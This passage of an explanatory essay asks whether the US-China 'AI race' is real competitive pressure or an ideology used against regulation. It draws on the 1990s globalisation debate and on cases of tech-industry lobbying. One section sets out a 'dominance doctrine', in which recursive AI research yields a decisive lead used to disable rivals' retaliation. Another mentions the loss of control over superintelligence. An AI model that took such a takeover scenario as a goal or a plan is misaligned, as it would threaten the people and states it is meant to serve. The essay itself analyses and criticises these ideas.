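# Is the "AI race" an ideology or a description of real competitive pressure?

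## What people mean when they say there is an AI race

The AI race is a common name for the competition to build and use artificial intelligence (AI), above all between the United States and China. Governments and technology companies use the phrase to explain why they are moving fast, and often to argue that safety rules would be a mistake. Critics say the race is a myth that people promote to avoid regulation. Much of the disagreement depends on which competition a speaker means, and on what else the speaker assumes when calling it a race.

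The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the standard American version of the claim: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the presidential advisers who signed the introduction, write that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". They recall the space race and call it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Their policy is to out-innovate competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers that hinder the private sector".

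This is pure race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one side will win and that therefore rewards speed. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) summed up the document as a green light for industry to move as fast as it likes, "all in the name of global competition". That slightly oversimplifies the plan, in which the White House also accepts "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation and proposes research on how to understand, control and test AI systems. But the plan's introduction presents regulation mainly as an obstacle to American victory.

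### Several races under one name

The historian Ferguson (2026) describes "two barely controlled AI races" in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. One is among around five companies, though he allows that the number may be as low as two or as high as a dozen, and the other is between the United States and China. People, including company leaders, often treat the two races as one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are direct rivals, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people.

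The difference matters for regulation. Suppose a federal rule covered all American frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Those companies would stay roughly where they were relative to one another, so anyone arguing that the rule would make them lose a race would have to point to a competitor the rule doesn't cover, most obviously China.

The contest with China also changes with what counts as winning. In a race to AGI, the winner is whoever builds it first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had this race in mind in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In a race for diffusion, success depends on how far AI spreads through an economy or to other countries. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the security analysts Kahl and Mitre,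 quotes Sacks's threshold for success: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." A country can do well in one of these races and badly in the other, and the two countries may not even be in the same one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American firms as pursuing AGI while Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

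A military arms race is another meaning of the term. The competitors are armed forces, and a better model is worth little until someone uses it in intelligence work, planning or autonomous weapons. Kahl and Mitre think the United States could lead in models and still lose this race, because its security agencies get new models late and buy slowly. Everyday usage blurs the line between commercial and military competition. In The Hill's report on the Action Plan, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, a financial firm, called the whole business "an AI arms race". The government's own wording also varies, with "military benefits" in the Plan's opening lines and "security benefits" in the version on the official web page *AI Action Plan*.

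How a safety rule would affect the race depends on which race the speaker means. Mandatory testing of frontier models might well delay a race to AGI, but it could help in a race to get AI widely adopted. The White House attributes slow adoption in health care and other large sectors to a complex regulatory landscape, but also to distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards".

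### Five claims between competition and deregulation

"There is a race, so deregulate" sounds like one step. Written out, it takes five claims:

1. Rivals compete.
2. They want the same prize.
3. Being first brings a lasting advantage.
4. Safety rules slow the leader enough to matter.
5. So rules should be cut.

Hardly anyone disputes claim 1, but it is a weak claim. Two bakeries on one street compete, and nobody says they are in a race. To be in a race, rivals have to want the same thing (claim 2), and it has to be something they cannot both have. A majority share of the world market for AI fits that description, but better cancer drugs do not, since a drug that Chinese scientists discover with AI can also cure Americans.

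The idea of a race depends mostly on claim 3, which has a mild and a strong form. In the mild form, the leader sets technical standards and wins customers who then find it hard to switch. The White House's Action Plan is closer to this form, since its opening ties the benefits to having the largest AI ecosystem rather than to building the first AGI. In the strong form, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals.

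*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind the strong form, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Proponents expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research, so that the number and skill of human researchers no longer limit progress. Each improvement in AI would then speed up the research that dvelops the next one, and even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up. The leader could use its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms, and defences strong enough to undo nuclear deterrence. It could eventually disarm its opponents with little loss or risk to itself and permanently stop their AI programmes.

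Each link in this reasoning is a forecast, and critics dispute several of them. A writer for Lawfare objects that the space race had an endpoint, a flag on the Moon, while AI has none, and that weapons developed in one country have historically spread fast to others able to build them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the ablest humans, can control it. If that is wrong, building it first brings no advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists loss of control as one of its three dangers.

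Claim 4 is about quantities, though people rarely state it that way. Most safety rules probably delay a developer, but the claim depends on whether they delay the leader by more than its lead. Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", a September 2026 essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If the lead is *L* months and the total delay is *D* months, the leader stays in front as long as *D* < *L*, assuming the rival does not speed up in the meantime. A rule that causes a two-week delay does not eliminate a six-month lead, although the delays from several such rules add up.

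One reply is that the lead has to stay large, but anyone who says this needs to say how large. Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, a person can keep believing claim 4 no matter how large the lead turns out to be.

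Claim 5 does not follow from the other four even if all of them are true. It also requires believing that losing the lead would be worse than the accidents or misuse that the rules are meant to prevent, and that there is no other way to keep the lead. A government could instead slow its rival through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, or try to agree with the rival that both will go more slowly. People can also favour deregulation for reasons unrelated to China. When Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris in February 2025, one of his complaints about heavy regulation was that it would "unfairly benefit incumbents".

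Ferguson, for example, accepts claim 1 but rejects claim 5. He thinks the companies and the superpowers are both racing, and he finds both races alarming. He lists nine constraints on them, including training data, lithography machines, electricity and investors' money, and worries that regulation in the United States is not one of the nine. He wants a détente with China, modeled on that of the Cold War and built on AI arms control, which he expects would also take some of the pressure off American companies.

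### Pressure, ideology and talk

Race framing may persuade so many people because it is accurate and the actors are under structural pressure. Structural pressure is an incentive that comes from the actors' situation and would push most others in their place the same way, whatever they believe or say. For example, a company might want three more months to test a model but know that its customers will have left for a competitor by then. The customers would still leave if the company had a more cautious chief executive.

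Another answer is that the race is an ideology, meaning a belief that spreads or persists because it serves someone's interests rather than because of the evidence for it. Companies that cite China when they lobby against AI rules are often suspected of promoting the belief for this reason. Such a belief can still be true, and a company may feel real pressure and also exaggerate it.

Talk of a race may also come first, with the race following. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) were early in treating the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. They thought either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. An analysis by Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, makes the related criticism that assuming AI is a race leaves people little room to ask whether winning it would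 be a good thing.

One mechanism that comes up often in these arguments is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards step by step, each because the others might. This can happen even if none of them wants low standards. If one developer drops a week of safety tests because it suspects a competitor of doing so, the competitor now has a reason to drop two. Kahl and Mitre also apply the term to countries, and consider it the one race with China that America should try to avoid.

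A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The United States might build a guarded computing centre to defend its networks. Chinese planners, who cannot see inside, prepare for the worst by building their own, and American planners then take the Chinese centre as proof that they were right to build theirs. Both sides end up less safe, though neither wanted to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the prospect of superintelligence could set off such a dilemma.

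### The framing from 2017 to late 2026

In July 2017 China's government published a national plan for AI, and a year later Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote about China's "ambitious goals for global leadership in AI". In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Key officials then became increasingly concerned with AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the commission proposed a Manhattan Project. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and signed one on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Trump signed three executive orders to implement parts of it, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* recounts.

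On 20 March 2026, Ferguson writes, the White House asked Congress to block state laws that conflict with the national strategy for AI dominance. In May the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). That month Trump also postponed an order on voluntary government review of new models, saying that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that"; he signed a weaker version on 2 June. Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. A day later Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Later in September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,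 2026). In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the trip that the two sides would use it to advance their dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Tencent's president has since told analysts that the Chinese company's model training will slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

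## How critics of globalisation argued that competitive pressure was a myth

Politicians made a similar argument about the whole economy in the 1990s. They said globalisation had every country competing for the same investment, so a government that taxed heavily or protected its workers would drive companies abroad. Harman (1996), in *Globalisation*, a critique from the Marxist left, reported the claim that even a minimum wage above about a third of median pay would scare investors away. Several scholars answered that much of the pressure was a myth. The dispute is now thirty years old, so researchers have had time to check the predictions.

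### Two models of the world economy

Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson's *Globalization in Question* (1996) became the best-known statement of the sceptical case. In the first chapter, Hirst and Thompson ask whether globalisation is a "necessary myth". People were citing growing trade and investment as proof of a global economy without defining one, so the book starts by describing two ideal types, pure models to compare with the real world.

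In an "inter-national" economy, the main units are national economies. Countries may trade and invest abroad a great deal, but what happens in each depends mostly on its own firms and government, and the government can adopt policies that international investors dislike. In a globalised economy, international markets absorb the national economies and reorganise them. Hirst and Thompson expected that in such an economy companies would lose their home base, unions would lose their bargaining power, and governments would find it hard to enforce their own rules. Even the strongest state could no longer impose its regulatory aims on others.

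Most of the data fitted the first model better. The world economy was very open before 1914, and some countries were more open then than they were decades later. British trade in goods fell from about 45 per cent of GDP in 1913 to 39 per cent in 1973, and Japan's fell from 31 to 18 per cent. Harman notes that about half of British investment was going abroad by the 1880s and 1890s. World trade shrank during the First World War and did not pass its 1913 level again until 1948, so part of the post-war boom was a recovery. Recovery does not explain all of it, because trade grew by about 9.9 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with 3.4 per cent between 1870 and 1913.

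Many multinational companies also kept most of their assets in their home countries. According to figures that Harman reproduces, in 1992–93 Japanese manufacturing multinationals held 97 per cent of their assets in Japan, and American ones held 70 per cent in the United States. British manufacturers were the exception, with only 39 per cent at home. About three quarters of the world's foreign investment was in North America, Western Europe or Japan, while the ten most important developing countries together had 16.5 per cent. Companies were evidently not moving everything to wherever wages were lowest. This last part of the case is weaker now that China has become the world's largest exporter of goods.

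Hirst and Thompson called it a myth that world markets were beyond anyone's control. They thought the major economies could regulate those markets together, and that the obstacle was that their elites did not want to. They did accept that there were important constraints on national industrial policy, according to a review of their book in Monthly Review.

The word "necessary" refers to the purpose the belief served. Held and McGrew, in *The Great Globalization Debate*, describe the sceptics' view that politicians used the myth to discipline their citizens. People who would resist a cut in benefits might accept it if they thought the world market required it. Monthly Review reports a more psychological explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s people were told to expect a capitalism without victims. Once they stopped believing in that, the idea of an unstoppable world market suited their disillusionment,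 and it also took away their hope of changing anything. The belief could still be true even if either explanation was right, so the data on trade and companies mattered a great deal to the argument.

### New Labour and the claim that there was no alternative

Britain's Labour Party, which Tony Blair led to victory in 1997 under the name New Labour, is a well-documented case of politicians using the argument. In *The Discourse of Globalisation and the Logic of No Alternative*, Watson and Hay (2003) examined speeches that Blair and Gordon Brown, who became his finance minister, gave before and after the election. They found that the two men drew on three different theories with the same practical conclusion.

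According to the business-school version, technology had merged national economies into a single market, and investors would punish any government that tried to expand its economy on its own. Political economists argued that governments depend on capital. Voters need companies for their jobs and politicians need voters, so politicians have to keep companies happy. If companies can move anywhere at no cost, the prospect of a left-wing government could be enough to make many of them leave. Economists added that elected governments are tempted to accept higher inflation before an election to reduce unemployment. Investors know this, and may take their money out of a country whose government is behaving well because of what they expect it to do later. To reassure them, the government has to limit its own power, for instance by letting an independent central bank set interest rates.

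Blair told business leaders in Singapore that in a global economy "the old ways won't do". Brown told British employers in 1996 that traditional national economic policies no longer had any relevance. But Labour also constantly promised to make British companies more competitive than their rivals, which it could not do if world markets really left governments powerless.

The party's reasons also changed while its policy stayed the same. Within a week of taking office, Labour handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England. Watson and Hay point out that before the election it had talked about reassuring the financial markets, but afterwards it defended the decision as necessary for Britain's competitiveness, which sounded more like serving the national interest than giving in to foreign investors. They argue that Labour needed middle-class voters in marginal seats who distrusted it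 on tax and spending, so it chose cautious policies to win them over, then used globalisation to present that choice as forced on it from outside.

The speeches partly support this. A party that keeps a policy but changes its justification probably had other reasons for wanting it. But speeches cannot show what Blair and Brown privately believed, and the pressure from investors was real, though Labour may have exaggerated how little choice it had. When the Bank became independent, a bond analyst at UBS called it "unbelievable to gain so much financial market credibility with such a simple move".

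Hirst (2000) argued in *Why Britain is too far ahead* that Britain was the only large industrial economy that had truly globalised, though its politicians talked as if it were struggling to keep up. Watson and Hay seem to disagree, since they describe British trade as de-globalising. The share of exports going to the rest of the European Union rose from 40 to 60 per cent between 1960 and the time they wrote. Both accounts can be right, because British manufacturers had most of their assets abroad while British exporters sold more and more to nearby countries.

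A belief about globalisation can also have effects whether or not it is true, because politicians act on it. Colin Hay and Ben Rosamond developed this point in *Globalization, European Integration and the Discursive Construction of Economic Imperatives* (2002). Suppose that companies would stay in a country with a 30 per cent tax on profits, but the finance minister thinks they are about to leave and cuts the rate to 25 per cent. Ministers in neighbouring countries conclude that a contest for investment has begun and cut their own rates. Taxes have now fallen as the theory of globalisation predicted, although no company planned to move. Watson and Hay think something like this happened with New Labour, whose reforms then served as further evidence of the constraints that had supposedly made them necessary.

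### Krugman on competitiveness

In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), the economist Paul Krugman denied that countries compete in the way that companies do. A company that keeps losing goes bankrupt, but countries do not go out of business. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, whereas countries are also one another's customers and suppliers. When Japan grows, Americans get a bigger market for their exports and better goods to import.

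Krugman then checked whether foreign competition could explain why American living standards had grown so slowly since the early 1970s. He compared how much Americans produced per hour of work with how much that output could buy, allowing for import and export prices. If the United States had been losing out in world markets, it would have had to sell its exports more cheaply, and purchasing power would have fallen well behind output. Annual growth in purchasing power per hour fell from 1.87 per cent in 1959–73 to 0.65 per cent in 1973–90, but growth in output per hour fell almost as much, from 1.85 to 0.73 per cent. Weak productivity growth at home therefore accounted for more than nine tenths of the slowdown, and the United States would have had that problem even without competitors.

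He thought leaders liked to talk about competitiveness because it was exciting and helped them justify or avoid hard choices. However, he made an exception for status and power. If another country grows faster, the United States can lose its place at the top even if Americans are just as well off as before. This exception, which matters little in an argument about living standards, is very important in one about AI.

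### What the sceptics may have missed

The political economist Susan Strange (1998), in *Globaloney?*, agreed that somebody needed to correct the more extreme claims about globalisation. But she objected that the sceptics Hirst and Thompson relied on aggregated and out-of-date statistics, and so failed to notice that power had shifted from states towards multinational companies. A company that keeps its headquarters and most of its factories in one country can still have gained a lot of influence over that country's government, because it can now credibly threaten to build the next factory somewhere else, and a table of its assets would not show this influence.

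Harman made a related point about production, even though he rejected the standard story of globalisation as firmly as Hirst and Thompson did. A billion pounds of foreign investment could pay for a hundred competing factories, or for a group of factories that each carry out one stage of the same process. The second arrangement ties countries together far more closely, even though the total investment is the same. Harman did not think it had become the norm. Ford and General Motors, for example, had talked about a "world car" in the late 1970s but went on building quite different cars in Europe and North America.

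Other critics objected to the ideal types. Pennell, in *Globalization*, argued that models this extreme could not account for partial change. If an economy counts as global only when governments have lost control of it, then even very large shifts short of that count as inter-national. Perraton (2001), in *The Global Economy*, reviewed the book's second edition and called its evidence a useful corrective to extreme views of globalisation, but thought the book's focus on those views led it to understate how much the international economy had changed. Held and McGrew report a similar reply from the other side of the debate, that talk of globalisation may well serve powerful interests in the West and also reflect real changes in how societies are organised.

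Monthly Review criticised Hirst and Thompson from the left as well, arguing that they were too optimistic about governments, which are caught between the demands of their workers and those of multinational companies backed by powerful states. On this view the pressure was real, but it came from political power and had little to do with efficient markets.

These objections weaken the conclusion that people drew from the sceptics' data, though most of the data still holds. Hirst and Thompson had good evidence that governments had not lost control of their economies, but much less about how far the pressure on governments had grown, which was the question that mattered to a minister deciding on a tax rate.

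### Taxes, welfare and environmental rules

If the strong version of globalisation had been right, countries should have raced to the bottom on taxes, benefits and standards. Corporate tax comes closest to fitting this prediction. Michael Devereux, Rachel Griffith and Alexander Klemm found in *Corporate Income Tax Reforms and International Tax Competition* (2002) that the average headline rate in the large rich economies fell from about 48 per cent in the early 1980s to about 35 per cent in 2001. Yet revenue stayed roughly stable as a share of GDP. Governments had also abolished many deductions and allowances, so companies paid a lower rate on a larger part of their profits. But the tax burden on the most profitable projects, which countries are especially keen to attract, did fall.

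*Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), by Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano, found that governments in 21 rich countries responded to one another's rates between 1982 and 1999. So tax competition was real, but a study of tax rates alone cannot show whether ministers were reacting to companies or, as Hay and Rosamond would suspect, to a shared belief about companies.

Governments could also raise corporate taxes again. Britain cut its main corporation tax rate from 52 per cent in the early 1980s to 19 per cent in 2017, then raised it to 25 per cent in 2023. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals, but in January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. The agreement shows that governments can limit tax competition if enough of them want to, and that one large country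 can seriously weaken the attempt.

Welfare spending did not collapse. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, public social spending rose from about 15 per cent of GDP in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2019. Dani Rodrik found in *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) that countries more exposed to trade tend to have larger public sectors, perhaps because voters want insurance against shocks from abroad. But total spending is a crude measure because it rises as the population ages, so a government can spend more overall while giving each pensioner or unemployed person less. Watson and Hay, who are critics of the globalisation thesis, say there is clear evidence of welfare cutbacks after allowing for ageing, unemployment and the rising cost of health care. Foreign competition may not have caused those cutbacks, and they think governments often had other motives.

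The prediction was least accurate for environmental policy. Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little sign that strict rules had driven industry abroad. One likely reason is that compliance made up only about 2 per cent of American industry's total production costs on average, though more for heavy polluters such as oil refineries and chemical plants. Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer compared 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000 in *Environmental Policy Convergence* (2008) and found that the countries' policies had become much more alike, mostly because of international agreements and because governments learned from each other. Competition between regulators did not seem to play a role.

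Sometimes trade even pushed standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too big for carmakers to give up, so they had to build cleaner cars. That made it cheaper for them to accept similar rules elsewhere. German manufacturers that exported to California had already paid for the technology, so they had reason to support stricter rules in Europe, which would burden their French and Italian competitors more.

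The effect depends on whether a rule applies to a product or to the factory that makes it. California could ban the sale of dirty cars in the state, wherever they were made. A rule on factory pollution does not apply to producers abroad, and a manufacturer might avoid it by moving.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Politicians in the 1990s were therefore describing a real pressure. Investors watched what governments did, and tax rates fell. But the politicians treated this limited pressure as total, which made a choice between policies look like a necessity. Critics who call the AI race an ideology say companies and governments are doing the same today.

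The globalisation and AI debates are most alike in the step from "rivals compete" to "so rules should be cut", where people tend to leave out the quantities. Ministers who warned that investment would leave did not say how much would go at what tax rate, and the people Qian spoke to in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. The research on taxes and the environment is a reason to ask for those numbers, because it found that globalisation had a visible effect on corporate tax rates and hardly any on environmental standards. Nobody could have worked out that difference from the general claim that countries compete.

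Vogel's distinction also applies to AI. A rule that developers must test a model before selling it in a large market covers foreign developers who want to sell there, so it need not put domestic ones at a disadvantage. A limit on how companies train models inside the country is more like a rule for factories, and a rival abroad can ignore it. We would need evidence about AI to know whether either kind of rule makes a country lose its lead, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for both.

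The comparison with trade is weaker for military power. Krugman's case rested on the fact that both sides can gain from trade, and he himself excluded status and power from it. Two countries can both become richer through AI, but they cannot both have the stronger army. A critic can therefore use his argument to dispute the claim that Chinese progress makes Americans poorer, but not the claim that it makes them less safe.

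The number of actors also differs. In the 1990s, pressure on governments came from thousands of investors and companies, and ministers could not negotiate with them as a group. The AI race, as Ferguson describes it, is between two superpowers and around five companies. This should make agreement easier than it was on a minimum tax, which needed more than 130 governments. It also makes it harder for any one actor to claim that it has no choice, since a country as large as the United States creates much of the pressure it says it is under. But a single defector can do far more harm when an agreement has only two parties.

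Critics of the AI race should also take Strange's complaint seriously. If statistics on trade and investment could be too old to show a shift in power during the 1990s, figures on AI can go out of date within months. A small or shrinking gap between two countries' models last year is weak evidence about the gap today.

The biggest difference is that the AI race might have a single winner. Hardly anyone in the globalisation debate thought that one country would permanently attract all the world's investment. Countries that fell behind could catch up, and those that cut too far could change course, as Britain did with its corporate tax. If a lead in AI brought a decisive strategic advantage, a country that underestimated the race might have no chance to correct the mistake. But that advantage is only a forecast, and if leads in AI are short and rivals can copy the leader, the competition looks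 much more like the one for investment.

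## The view that the race is an ideology serving deregulation

Critics who call the AI race an ideology make much the same case that Watson and Hay made about New Labour. They say AI companies wanted light regulation for their own reasons, and that competition with China let them present it as being in the national interest. Their evidence is mainly a record of who brought up China, when, and what they were asking for at the time.

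### What the critics argue

In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that wants tighter control of the big technology companies, drew attention to talk of an "AI arms race", and in 2023 it published a longer analysis. It argued that the idea had by then grown from an occasional talking point into something close to official doctrine. Companies and their allies cited China when they opposed privacy laws and antitrust laws, which limit monopolies, and when they asked for public money. One of the institute's examples was a commission on AI and national security, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt and another of its leaders founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with the same goals.

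In 2025 the AI Now Institute argued that the companies had come to want investment, subsidies and government customers as well as freedom from regulation. If a company's success is a matter of national security, anyone who tries to hold it to account seems to be harming the country, and the government can hardly let it go bankrupt.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who warned about talk of an AI race with Stephen Cave in 2018, made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, Chinese companies could still be competing hard for customers. Amadori and colleagues quote a statement of the same view, which adds that the existing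 race to AGI is mostly among US companies. Whether that is right depends on what China is trying to achieve, and critics of the race story point out that China's national AI strategy hardly mentions AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh then wrote a history of the idea, *When the Chips are Down* (2026), with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, traces the idea from 2017 through testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to government. In her account, each group used the race to ask for something different. Defence companies wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in 2022 his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million. Under Biden, officials and think tanks wanted to cut off China's supply of chips. After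 January 2025 the main demand was deregulation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI.

Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy publication, connects the last change to business interests. It argues that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the chip controls and wanted to sell abroad. The government's priority then moved from keeping chips away from rivals to exporting American chips, data storage and models worldwide.

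Unlike New Labour, which kept its policy but changed its reasons, politicians here reversed the policy while still citing the race. This suggests that the race alone did not determine the policy. But the reversal may also reflect a sincere disagreement about which race they were in, since "the race with China" can mean a race to AGI or a race for diffusion. Biden's officials were thinking of a race to AGI, in which it makes sense to deny a rival chips. Sacks was thinking of a race for diffusion, in which it makes sense to sell them.

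### Why an industry might exaggerate a foreign threat

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) offers a general theory of how interest groups inflate threats. Snyder wanted to explain why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan expanded so aggressively that other countries united against them. His explanation starts with who profits from expansion and who pays for it. A battle fleet brings large profits to a few shipbuilders, while millions of taxpayers each pay a little. The same reasoning can apply to AI regulation. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $50 million each and be worth $3 to each of 330 million Americans. The rule would be worth almost $1 billion and cost about half that, but only the companies would have a reason to hire lobbyists.

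A single group is seldom strong enough to get its way, so several groups trade favours, which Snyder calls logrolling. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy got a fleet that alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs that angered Russia. Germany ended up with more enemies than any of these groups had wanted. To win public support, the groups spread what Snyder calls strategic myths, such as the belief that the country had to expand or its enemies would strangle it. They often knew more about the subject than anyone who might have contradicted them. Some of them, or their successors, came to believe the myths, which he calls blowback.

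*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying to cases of this kind. The comparison works well for technical questions, since developers know far more than officials about what their next models will be able to do. It works less well for China's intentions, because intelligence agencies know more about those than a chief executive in California does. Snyder also thought democracies were less prone to this problem than states run by a few powerful interest groups, because voters who suffer the consequences can remove the government.

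Kerry McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on old racist images of East Asians as technically brilliant and amoral, and on the idea of a clash of civilisations. These ideas might make the threat from China easy to exaggerate, and could explain why audiences ask for so little evidence about its aims, though a government can still be a threat when people describe it in racist terms.

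### Facebook's warnings about China

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese internet companies. He accepted that companies should ask users for special consent to use facial recognition, but said Americans had to be able to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors". A photographer caught his notes, which the AI Now Institute quotes. They included a reply for use if a senator proposed breaking up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

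Opponents of regulation repeated the argument whenever Congress considered new rules. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that four antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or had links to. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China to oppose a federal privacy bill. None of these five bills became law, but the companies also lobbied against them in many other ways, so nobody can say how much the references to China contributed.

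The AI Now Institute challenges the facts behind the race argument as well as the motive. Opponents of the privacy bills claimed that Chinese companies could do what they liked with people's data. This was wrong, because China was passing a series of data protection laws. Chinese regulators were also fining Alibaba and Tencent under antitrust law while American lobbyists were saying that antitrust law would help China. The institute acknowledges that the Chinese state still spies on its citizens.

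Zuckerberg had an interest in describing a competitive threat, but the threat was real. Within a few years, the Chinese-owned app TikTok had taken a large share of young people's attention from Facebook and Instagram. In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell Instagram and WhatsApp, largely because Meta now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube.

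### California's safety bill

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks before release and keep the ability to shut them down. According to Transformer, it was the first American proposal to require such tests. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

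The website's warning is claim 4 without estimates of how many months the tests would take or how far behind China was. The bill also applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, so it was closer to Vogel's rule for cars than to a rule for factories.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it singled out models for their size and cost and paid too little attention to how risky their uses were. He did not cite China as a reason, and critics suspect that industry pressure influenced him more than the reasons he gave. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

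### OpenAI's proposals for the Action Plan

OpenAI has long told the government that there is an AI race. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the Action Plan. According to Transformer, the document mentions China more than 30 times and connects it to every proposal. Some of these connections make sense, for example that a country short of data centres will train fewer models. The one for copyright is more suspicious. OpenAI wanted to train on copyrighted works without permission, and wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, the race was "effectively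 over". Ignoring copyright does give a developer more data, but OpenAI was already defending this practice in court against the New York Times and would have needed the exemption even if China had no AI industry.

OpenAI also wanted relief from state laws in exchange for voluntarily working with the federal government. The Action Plan gave it part of what it wanted. The White House promised faster permits for data centres and more use of AI in government, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds. The plan did not change copyright law, although Trump said at its launch that companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent in comments, many with similar requests, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate.

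### The campaign against state laws

Companies that operate across the United States would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. This preference is reasonable in any industry and has nothing to do with China. The legal way to get a single set of rules is preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter.

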